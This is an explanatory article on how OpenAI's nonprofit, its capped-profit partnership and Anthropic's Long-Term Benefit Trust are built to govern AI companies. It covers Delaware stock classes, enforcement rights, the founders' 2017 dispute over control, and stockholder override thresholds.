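# Nonprofit control and benefit trusts as custodians of transformative AI

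## The problem these bodies are meant to solve, and the legal tools they use

OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build some of the most capable artificial intelligence, each share control of their business with a body that exists to serve a public purpose. OpenAI's is a nonprofit, which took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Both are custodian bodies, which are boards or trusts that hold power over an AI company so that it serves the public as well as its investors. The founders of both companies had in mind transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

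Advanced AI takes very large sums to build, and most of the people who can supply them are investors, who want something in return. In December 2024, two months after raising $6.6 billion, OpenAI wrote that "we once again need to raise more capital than we'd imagined". It added that investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. Conventional equity normally comes with votes to elect the board of directors, which picks the chief executive. The board and chief executive decide what the company builds, how long it tests a new model and when it releases it. A company that sells enough ordinary shares to pay for its research therefore usually gives up control over how that research is used.

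*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 announcement of its trust, bases its argument on externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on people who never agreed to a transaction. Customers and suppliers can hold out for better terms, but people who live downwind of a factory cannot, and neither can the public when a company releases a dangerous model. Anthropic expected ordinary corporate governance to serve such outsiders worse as externalities grow, and it thought that those of AI might be larger than any before. The company was defending its own structure, but the reasoning holds whether or not one trusts Anthropic, and it applies equally well to OpenAI. Anthropic also wrote that public benefit and commercial success seldom conflict from day to day, and that it designed the trust with extreme events in mind. If so, a year without such events reveals little about a custodian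 body.

### Boards, votes and classes of stock

The people and funds that hold a corporation's shares, or stock, are its stockholders. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its rules matter most. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. Stockholders elect the directors, usually once a year. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win. Someone with 51 of 100 shares can therefore outvote everyone else for each seat and fill the entire board. A majority can also remove directors between elections, normally without giving a reason.

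The directors appoint the officers. The state's guide for the public, *The Delaware Way*, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's tasks, along with long-term plans and strategy. Stockholders vote on some major transactions, but they do not decide whether a product goes on sale. If they dislike the chief executive's decisions, they have to elect other directors, who may appoint a new chief executive. A custodian body that works through board seats influences the company in the same indirect way.

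The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* lets a company separate voting power from claims on its profits. The company's certificate of incorporation, or charter, which is the founding document it files with the state, may create several classes of stock with full votes, limited votes or none, and may set each class's share of the profits separately. Facebook and Google, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* recounts, gave founders shares with ten votes each, while the public got shares with one vote or none. A custodian can use the same device. A charter may give one class the sole right to elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. Anthropic's trust holds its power this way, through a single share that carries votes but no money, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

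How a custodian holds its votes starts to matter once the company needs more capital. In May 2025 OpenAI promised that its nonprofit would keep control but did not explain how. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, described the options to Engadget. He said a nonprofit with most of the shares in a single class would be in charge "at least for a while". If it holds 510 of 1,000 shares and the company sells 200 new ones to investors, its stake falls to 42.5 percent, and it can lose every board seat. Dorff thought a separate class of shares would be more stable, either with extra votes or, "even better", with a right to elect a majority of the board. The company can sell any number of ordinary shares without affecting the right to elect that majority.

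But a right in the charter lasts only as long as the charter stays the same. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* generally requires a board resolution and then a majority vote of the outstanding stock to amend a charter. If the amendment would harm the special rights of one class, a majority of that class must also approve it in a separate vote, even if the charter gives the class no say. A custodian with its own class of stock can therefore block such an amendment, but this can protect it much less than a full veto would, because the Delaware Code also lets a charter make a class's voting power depend on outside events, including decisions by other people. Founders could write in from the start that the custodian's share loses its votes if a large enough majority of the other stockholders wishes it, with no need for a later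 amendment.

### Three legal forms, and who can go to court

Directors are chosen by vote, but what they owe, and to whom, depends on the organisation's legal form. In an ordinary corporation, they have a fiduciary duty to act loyally and carefully towards the corporation and its stockholders. *The Delaware Way* explains that, under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess directors who have no conflict of interest and who act with care and in good faith. Directors are still meant to seek the best lawful outcome for stockholders, and sometimes that leaves them only one option. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. In his view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing an offer so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's worth, even if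 they thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum.

A charitable nonprofit corporation has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duty to the purpose in its charter, and if the nonprofit controls a business, they must use that control for the same purpose. Unlike a company's directors, they can also amend the charter without an outside vote. The Delaware Code requires only a majority of the nonprofit's governing body, unless the charter provides otherwise.

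Since there are no owners to object, enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, who acts for the public. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a memorandum signed by both sides, describes the office as having "primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts", which extends to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. Delaware's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring plans for more than a year before declaring that she had no objection, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

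California's *Corporations Code section 5142* also lets the nonprofit itself sue, along with its officers and directors, anyone with a contractual or property claim on the assets, and a "relator", a private person whom the attorney general allows to bring the case. Officers and directors are often the people whose conduct is in question, so in practice much depends on the attorney general's willingness to act. Members of the public are not on this list. The Supreme Court of California has said that the general rule requires "some definite interest in the property", which neither a chatbot's users nor the people whose work it might replace have. It is less clear whether California's list applies to OpenAI's nonprofit, which is a Delaware corporation. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) mentioned that its critics had raised the choice between the two states' laws.

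The Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and one or more public benefits named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The duty is loose, because directors fulfil it with any decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not such that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Dropping the public benefit from the charter also takes no special majority, since the subchapter sets no higher threshold for this than for other amendments.

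Only stockholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and only if they together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, meet an alternative dollar threshold. An attorney general who owns no shares cannot bring that suit. Nor can the people who are supposed to benefit, because under the Delaware Code directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. The company must report to its stockholders every two years on how it has promoted that benefit, but it need not publish the report.

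The PBC form mostly gives directors permission to weigh the public's interests alongside stockholders'. In STVP's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), a Stanford transcript, an Anthropic speaker thought the form would leave the company "somewhat legally protected from shareholder lawsuits" if it held back a future model it did not yet consider safe. That seems right, though the business judgment rule would probably give an ordinary board some protection too, if it could tie the delay to the company's long-term interests. Anthropic did not think permission was enough. It wrote that the form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders or align their incentives with the public's.

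In an ordinary trust, a founder (the settlor) hands property to trustees, who manage it for named beneficiaries. Those beneficiaries can sue trustees who shortchange them. A purpose trust serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to sue to hold the trustees accountable. Delaware gives this role to an "enforcer". Under the current statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the trust's terms may appoint one. If they do not, or if the last enforcer is no longer willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery, the state's court for corporate and trust disputes, appoints one. By default, people may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer only if they have an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest". If the purpose is the good of humanity, this default excludes nearly everyone the trust is supposed to help.

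The settlor may also sue, and may designate others to do so, under the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions*. The same provisions let the settlor greatly reduce the trustees' duties, but not excuse wilful misconduct. Since August 2025, when the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* became law, the terms of a trust, including one that already existed, may reserve the right to sue to a single person. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted Anthropic's trust, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They present this as accountability to balance the trustees' independence. It also means that if the trustees neglect the public, the parties who can enforce the trust are the company they oversee and its investors.

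### Four questions for any custodian body

A company can combine these forms, and two companies with the same label may give their custodians very different amounts of power. Four questions reveal these differences.

1. Who elects and removes the people in charge?
2. Who can change or abolish the arrangement?
3. Who can enforce its duties?
4. What has the body done when its purpose and the company's interests conflicted?

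Charters, trust agreements and statutes answer the questions about election, change and enforcement. For the last one there is only conduct to go by.

Tern, an invented company, builds AI models. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation with 1,000 shares and five directors. Investors own 999 Class A shares, which receive all the profits and elect two directors. A purpose trust owns the one Class B share, which receives no profits but elects the other three directors. Through this majority, the trust chooses the chief executive. The investors cannot remove the trust's three directors without cause. But the trustees pick their own successors, so nobody outside the trust has a say in who the trustees are.

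The investors would need the trust's consent to remove Class B from Tern's charter, because Class B votes separately on any change that harms it. But under the same charter, the Class B share loses its vote if the holders of 85 percent of Class A demand it. Three funds own 850 Class A shares, which is enough for them to end the trust's power whenever they agree to. Everyone at Tern, including the trustees, knows this.

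An investor with 20 shares has the 2 percent needed to sue the directors for neglecting the balance. The trust has only one share, so on a plain count of shares it cannot bring that suit alone and has to rely on its power to replace directors. The trust agreement allows only Tern to enforce it against the trustees. If they stop acting, no one else can complain to a court, and the company may benefit from their inaction.

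Suppose Tern finishes a model. Its safety staff want six more months of tests, but its largest customer will leave if the model isn't out in two, and the board votes to release it. If the trustees demand the board's reasons, find them poor and replace a director, their formal power has worked at least once. Their control of three board seats is a much weaker check if they never hear of the staff's request. If the trustees do nothing, an outsider would need some record of their reasons to tell whether they looked into the release and judged it sound.

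## 2015 to 2020: OpenAI's nonprofit and its cap on investors' profits

OpenAI's founders first tried to do without investors. In December 2015 they launched it as a Delaware nonprofit, which had no stockholders and would rely on donations. Seven months earlier Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had written to Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. He proposed a project whose technology would belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit". Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made this email public, along with much of the founders' correspondence until 2019.

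In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the project's technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was unclear what that required, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By November the plan was a board of Musk, Altman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders by majority vote. Altman also wanted a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Under both plans, a few people whom the public had no part in choosing would judge what was good for the world.

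Musk doubted OpenAI's nonprofit form and told Altman, in an email that OpenAI (2024) published, that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better. But the nonprofit form helped with hiring. OpenAI expected to pay less than its rivals. On launch day, when Google's London laboratory DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to the new staff, Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind could not claim to be doing the right thing.

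The founding certificate committed the nonprofit to technology that would "benefit the public", and to open-sourcing it "when applicable" (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, 2024). Donations fell far short of the founders' hopes. Musk had wanted to announce a commitment of $1 billion and had promised to cover whatever others did not give. By OpenAI's own count, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else (Fortune, 2024). Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, estimated in January 2018 that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016 alone, excluding computing costs.

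### The founders' argument over who should control AGI

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's researchers had concluded that progress depended on computing power. Sutskever wanted to expand their cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he thought less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In July Greg Brockman, another co-founder, noted after a meeting that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. The founders then spent about six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company.

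Musk asked for between 50 and 60 percent of the equity and to be chief executive. Under his plan for the board, his investment round would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats, so he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He expected this to change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen members. At sixteen, his four seats would give him 25 percent of the votes. He said that in his experience, boards of good and smart people were reasonable and their decisions hardly ever came down to a single vote.

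Under Musk's plan, nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. This was a flaw because any two of his four appointees could have kept a seven-member board from growing, which would have left him in control for as long as they wished.

Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted the proposed structure, but on 20 September 2017 they emailed Musk and Altman to explain why they had changed their minds. The structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want that, but his conduct in the negotiation suggested that control mattered a great deal to him, and they feared he would choose to keep it once the company was close to AGI. Musk had argued that their greatest power was their freedom to leave. They replied that when AGI was close, the company would matter far more than any individual, so a resignation would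 change little. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a structure that would let one person become a dictator if he chose.

They also worried about Altman. They did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and they asked how AGI connected to his "political goals", a passage that ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* highlighted. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, and that they had not pressed the question of control because their own equity looked good enough. Two people who cared about the danger had almost given up control for a stake in the company, which is some evidence that the people who make such decisions should not hold equity.

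Musk ended the talks within minutes and refused to keep funding OpenAI unless the others firmly committed to staying. OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit, and it chose emails that supported this point. But the court records contain the same thread in almost the same words.

For a few months OpenAI seemed likely to remain a nonprofit. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that it should try its best to do so, because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". He also reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. OpenAI had already considered selling digital tokens to the public, but its safety staff had concerns and Musk refused to support the sale. Musk preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, and he left the board in February after the others declined. In March Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told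 him that Altman's latest idea was for four or five large companies to invest and for OpenAI to cap their return at 50 times what they put in.

### DeepMind's bid for independence from Google

In the same years, the founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, were asking Google for a similar structure. One of their ideas was to use a legal form that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) excerpts the Wall Street Journal's report on the outcome. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, told staff on a video call that the effort was over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

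This was the first of these designs to fail, and it failed before it held any power. Google already owned DeepMind, so it chose the directors and could turn down any new structure. The founders had little to bargain with except their willingness to stay. The ethics board was a poor substitute for a custodian because most of its members worked for the company they might have had to oppose.

OpenAI's nonprofit was in a much better position. It had no owner, and it held all the power before the first investor arrived, so anyone who wanted a share of the profits had to accept its terms.

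### How the 2019 partnership worked

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which took over most of the staff (OpenAI, 2019). It was a limited partnership, a legal form in which a general partner runs the business, while limited partners put in money, share the profits and normally take no part in management. Investors became limited partners, as did employees with a stake.

The nonprofit controlled the partnership through a small company called OpenAI GP LLC, according to Aprill and colleagues, who are scholars of nonprofit and tax law. The nonprofit was the company's only member, and the company was the partnership's general partner, so the nonprofit's board controlled the partnership's decisions. The limited partners elected nobody, so OpenAI could add as many of them as it liked without weakening the nonprofit's control. Aprill and colleagues infer from a tax filing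 that by 2021 the nonprofit's interest in a subsidiary of the partnership was 50 percent or less, though the nonprofit was still in charge.

OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's board to hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, including every decision to pay money out to investors or employees. The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could have a stake. Three of the eight, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the partnership.

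The announcement did not explain whether the rule treated Reid Hoffman as having a stake. He sat on the board, and his charitable foundation was one of the first investors. The rule also covered only financial interests. Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had never had any equity. If so, the rule left him free to vote on how much to pay the investors, even though his job as chief executive depended on a company that needed their goodwill.

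The documents that investors and employees signed opened with a warning, in large purple boxes, that the partnership existed to advance the nonprofit's mission and that this duty took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The general partner could put all the cash back into research without owing the limited partners anything. The warning also included the sentence "The Partnership may never make a profit". The investors agreed that the OpenAI Charter, the 2018 document that states the mission, took priority even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. A later agreement, for the subsidiary in which Microsoft held its interest, included advice to investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

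Unlike the warnings of losses in most prospectuses, this one changed what the managers owed. OpenAI's managers had to put the mission ahead of investors' interests, whereas those of a public benefit corporation have to balance the two. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes former OpenAI employees, pointed out that OpenAI created this duty by contract, in the subsidiary's operating agreement. Usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and the public was not a party to this one.

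In the same 2022 message, Altman also described a power that would let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". OpenAI did not mention this power in those terms in its 2019 announcement, but it did tell investors that they could lose their entire stake if the mission required it.

### What the cap meant in dollars

Under the capped-profit structure, each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, and the nonprofit would receive anything above it. For the first round, the cap was 100 times the investment, twice the figure Altman had discussed a year earlier.

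An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If the investor's share would have been worth $3 billion without the cap, the other $2 billion would have gone to the nonprofit. The table shows the same investment at several levels of success.

| Value of the share without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | nothing |
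| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $19 billion |

The terms in the first two rows drew much of the criticism. TechCrunch pointed out on the day of the announcement that the cap would not take effect until a $10 million investment had grown to $1 billion. Very few investments grow a hundredfold, so in nearly every foreseeable case OpenAI's investors would have kept as much as investors in any other start-up. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, recalled that so many people were yelling about the change that he decided not to share his own post on it widely.

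OpenAI defended the figure as "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and expected lower multiples in later rounds. It also argued that if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff. This answer is compatible with the objection, because OpenAI designed the cap for the case where one company builds AGI and earns more than any business in history. The nonprofit would then have received nearly everything, but if OpenAI had merely become a very large company, the cap would have given the public little or nothing.

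The profit OpenAI had to make before the cap took effect also depended on how much it raised. At a multiple of 100, investors who had put in a total of $1 billion could have received $100 billion before any of their share passed to the nonprofit. With $10 billion invested, they could have received $1 trillion. Lower multiples were therefore essential to the design, but OpenAI said only that it expected them, and it negotiated each investor's cap privately.

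OpenAI became extremely successful sooner than the critics had thought likely. In 2025 investors valued it at about $300 billion. If the first round valued it at $3 billion or less, as some observers have assumed, its value had grown at least a hundredfold in six years. The early stakes had grown less because later investment had diluted them, but reaching the cap was no longer a remote possibility.

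By then OpenAI had already loosened the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise it by 20 percent a year from 2025. If those increases compound, a cap of 100 times the investment becomes nearly 250 times after five increases. The investor with $10 million could then keep up to about $2.5 billion, and in the $3 billion case the nonprofit would receive roughly $500 million instead of $2 billion. OpenAI removed the caps altogether in October 2025. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes an earlier letter in which Altman explained that caps made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not with many strong companies in the field. That is a weak argument against having a cap at all, since competition that keeps profits down also keeps them below the cap.

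### Microsoft's investment and the AGI clause

In July 2019, four months after the announcement, Microsoft invested $1 billion. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft now owned a "significant but not majority" stake in the for-profit company. Some of the money was likely to return to Microsoft, because OpenAI would run its research mainly on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also became the preferred partner for turning OpenAI's technology into products.

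In March OpenAI had written that it could create the most value by "exclusively" developing new technology, without commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to make money only after it had built safe AGI. Five days before publication, Altman had sent Musk a draft that included an exception for "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing", but the published version left it out.

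The agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI, a limit that mattered for the mission. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It wrote at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and its web page on the company's structure later explained that Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms apply only to technology that comes before AGI. The nonprofit's board decides when OpenAI has reached that point.

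Suppose OpenAI builds five models and Microsoft sells the first four under its licence. The board then finds that the fifth meets the definition of AGI. Under the AGI clause, Microsoft keeps its rights to the first four but gets none to the fifth. By OpenAI's description, Microsoft would still have its claim to profits, up to its cap.

On paper, the clause let the board cut off the company's largest backer just when the technology became most valuable, but this power would have been hard to use. No agreed test shows when a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, so Microsoft could have disputed any declaration. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power and probably for its next investment. The board therefore had reasons to delay a declaration, but OpenAI also stood to gain from making one, because it would then be free to sell its best model elsewhere. These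 incentives would have made it difficult for the board to treat the matter as a purely technical judgment.

### Who held power in 2020

In 2020 the nonprofit's directors ran OpenAI. Investors and staff had no votes, and nobody outside the board could vote the directors out. Altman's 2015 plan had the board elect its own new members and gave the public no role. The directors could dismiss the chief executive through their control of the general partner, although he was one of them. According to Fortune, Microsoft had a right to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not yet used it. One seat in eight or nine would not have given Microsoft control, but it would have put the largest investor on the board meant to restrain investors.

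The same directors held most of the power to change the arrangement, and could normally amend the nonprofit's charter themselves. The purpose in the original certificate included developing and distributing AI technology and referred to open source, whereas the later text, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The later wording fits the mission better, but it is vaguer, so a breach is harder to prove. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might update the partnership's structure "as the world changes". Investors could not vote to abolish that structure, but they could refuse to supply more money unless it changed, and OpenAI expected to need billions.

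Enforcement rested with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Aprill and colleagues stress that the directors' duties ran to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. An investor who complained that OpenAI had put safety before profit would have been referred to the warning in the purple box, and a member of the public would normally have had no standing to sue. Public Citizen, a consumer group, later reminded California's attorney general that state law allows a suit to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. That remedy is drastic, and it may not apply to a Delaware charity. Short of such a suit, an attorney general would have had to learn of a problem inside a private company and then persuade a judge that the directors had misread a purpose as broad as the benefit of humanity.

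So nearly everything depended on the directors. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, describes the discretion that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards as "outsized", and in 2020 OpenAI's board had more discretion than almost any other company's. The founders had refused in 2017 to let one man control AGI. The structure they built two years later addressed that concern, as long as the directors were independent of the chief executive and willing to overrule him.

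Up to 2020, the board had done little by which to judge it. It had agreed to share future profits in return for capital while keeping voting control, a better deal than DeepMind's founders ever got from Google. But no public record from those years shows the board blocking a release, refusing a payout or overruling Altman on a question where the mission and the company's interests diverged.

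## 2021 to 2023: how Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was designed

The seven people who founded Anthropic in 2021 had all worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who became chief executive, had written most of the OpenAI Charter. The founders made Anthropic a Delaware public benefit corporation with voting stockholders instead of putting a nonprofit in charge, and planned a separate body that would gradually gain the right to elect most of the directors. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, from May 2024, draws on interviews with Amodei and Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, about the reasons for this design.

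### Why Anthropic has voting stockholders

Anthropic's seven founders believed they had to build the most capable models to study their dangers, and that required investors' money. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Vox in July 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the need for experiments on such models. Vox noted that one could call this argument "more than a little self-serving". Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion by then, and a leaked pitch deck showed that it wanted up to $5 billion more within two years.

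OpenAI had raised billions under a nonprofit, so the need for capital does not by itself explain the choice. But OpenAI gave its investors no votes and warned them that the mission came first, while Anthropic gave some investors votes and a seat on the board. Anthropic's directors also have to weigh all stockholders' returns. Morley and colleagues, who drafted the trust as outside lawyers, attribute this to the founders' belief that safety and commercial success "go hand in hand". If the founders are right, directors who balance the two will seldom have to give up much of either, but if they are wrong, Anthropic's directors have more freedom to favour investors than OpenAI's had.

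It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's example influenced the design. Amodei told TIME that Anthropic's checks and balances made a crisis like OpenAI's "much harder", and Israel had assured nervous investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Both spoke after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. Neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor Morley and colleagues mention OpenAI's nonprofit.

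The founders added a trust because the public benefit form is, in Israel's words, "a flexibility, not a mandate", and if ordinary stockholders elect all the directors, they can choose people who will never use that flexibility. Israel said that a company gains commercially from having the best model on the market for longer, while longer testing gives its safety researchers more confidence. The founders did not want to be "railroaded" into a launch before they were sure the model was safe.

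### The Class T stock and the phase-in

In 2021, Anthropic wrote the first version of the trust, called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into the investment documents for its Series A, its first large funding round. Later investors therefore bought their shares knowing that they might one day lose control of the board. The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023, and Anthropic used the interval to test the legal structure with outside lawyers and look for trustees.

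When the Series C round closed in May 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold. The stock gives the Trust the right to elect and remove certain directors. Vox reported that the Trust cannot sell the stock and receives no dividends on it. Morley and colleagues say the stock still carries a very small financial claim.

At the time the board had four members. Dario Amodei was one, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, represented the common stockholders. Luke Muehlhauser, who made grants on AI governance at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, represented the Series A investors. Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist, held a new seat for investors in the Series C and later rounds. The Trust would first elect a fifth director, then take over the right to fill Muehlhauser's and Daniela Amodei's seats, giving it three of the five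 directors. The other stockholders would keep two, one for the common stock and one for investors.

Either a set date or the company's fundraising could trigger each stage. Under the charter's definition, which a reader quoted in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, the final stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The 2027 date fits Anthropic's promise that the Trust would elect a majority "within 4 years". Anthropic met the fundraising condition first, and the Trust gained the right to a third seat in November 2024, about two and a half years before the deadline.

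Tying the Trust's power to fundraising made sense, because a company that raises more money can build more dangerous models and has more investors pressing it for returns. The leaked pitch deck suggests that the founders could have expected to reach the milestone early, since another $5 billion would have taken the total past $6 billion. One weakness was that the board itself had to determine that the company had reached the milestone, and the Trust elected only a minority of the board until then.

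Anthropic gave two reasons for the delay. It wanted time to correct an experimental structure, and it thought a young company works best when few parties have a say in its governance. During those years the Trust could not decide anything alone, because its one director on a board of five could question and argue with the other four but not outvote them.

Even when it has elected a majority of the board, the Trust cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model. It can only replace the directors it elects, which takes time, and a release can happen within days. Anthropic expected the Trust to work mainly through incentives. In its example, the company's leaders test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or protect them from theft by foreign states, because most of the directors overseeing them answer to the Trust.

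### The trustees and their duties

Anthropic announced five trustees in 2023:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who led the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Kanika Bahl, who led Evidence Action, a development charity
- Jason Matheny, who led the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies AI safety
- Zach Robinson, the interim head of Effective Ventures US, which supports projects in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good

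The five trustees had no equity in Anthropic and received what Vox called "modest" pay. This removed the problem that Sutskever and Brockman admitted to in 2017, when the prospect of a financial return made them careless about control. Vox also noted how many of the five came from effective altruism. The movement had taken the dangers of advanced AI seriously for years, so its members were plausible candidates, but they were a narrow group to act for all of humanity.

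After a year-long search, Anthropic itself chose the first five trustees who would oversee it. TIME reported that the company's executives made the choice, Anthropic said its board did, and Israel told Vox that the board and "some observers" did. After that, the trustees choose their own colleagues and successors for one-year terms, so they regularly judge one another. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but Israel said that the executives have no veto.

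A disadvantage of short terms is that a trustee who insists on confronting the company has to win over fellow trustees, who can decline to reappoint him after a few months. Still, Anthropic cannot remove him directly, and a board chosen by investors would probably give a dissenting director less protection.

The Trust's purpose matches the company's, including its commercial side, so trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic responsibly balances profit with its mission. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether this includes a positive duty to see that Anthropic makes a profit, and why Anthropic set up a purpose trust instead of a charitable one, which a state attorney general would normally supervise. The answer to the first question depends on the wording of the trust agreement. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter described the public benefit as the "cultural, social and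 technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's "long term benefit". The new phrase draws attention to distant consequences, but a breach of either version would be hard to prove.

Under a separate agreement with Anthropic, trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding effort that clearly outweighs the benefit. It must also tell the Trust in advance about actions that could "significantly alter the corporation or its business". From July 2024, for instance, it had to give the Trust five calendar days' notice before selling or transferring stock with at least half of the total voting power. The notice requirement does not give the Trust a right to block these actions. Five days may be enough to replace a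 director or call a lawyer, but it is hardly enough to investigate a complicated deal. It is also unclear from the published description whether an ordinary model release requires notice.

### How stockholders can override the Trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the Trust or its powers. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors can also agree on one, but only until the Trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board, because the trustees could then choose the directors whose consent they needed. Finally, under the failsafe, a large enough majority of stockholders can make changes without the trustees' consent.

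Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wrote that it is rare to get something like this right on the first try. Nobody outside the Trust elects the trustees, so if they stopped meeting, fell out with each other or began to pursue some private cause, the company might be stuck with them permanently unless there was an override. Anthropic also said that the majorities required for an override would increase as the Trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience with it and the stakes would be higher.

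Morley and colleagues add another reason for the override, that it "safeguards the interests of stockholders" against the trustees' actions, which is a different aim from correcting mistakes. Trustees who see a flaw in the design can agree to fix it by one of the other routes, so stockholders need the failsafe only when the trustees refuse. They might refuse because they are incompetent, or because they are doing the job Anthropic gave them. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that describes Anthropic's model as better than OpenAI's, but not as a resolution of the tension between mission and money. The paper identifies the investors' power of termination as the key difference between the two models.

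Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers published the required majorities. In June 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, obtained the charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, from the State of Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the thresholds in the version then in force. They distinguish common stock, which founders and employees typically hold, from the preferred stock that investors buy in numbered rounds. Until November 2025, a change to the Trust's rights in the charter needed one of two things:

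- a majority of the founders' voting common stock, a majority of the Series A stock, and a majority of the votes of all other voting preferred stock; or
- 75 percent of all votes on general matters, leaving out those of the Trust.

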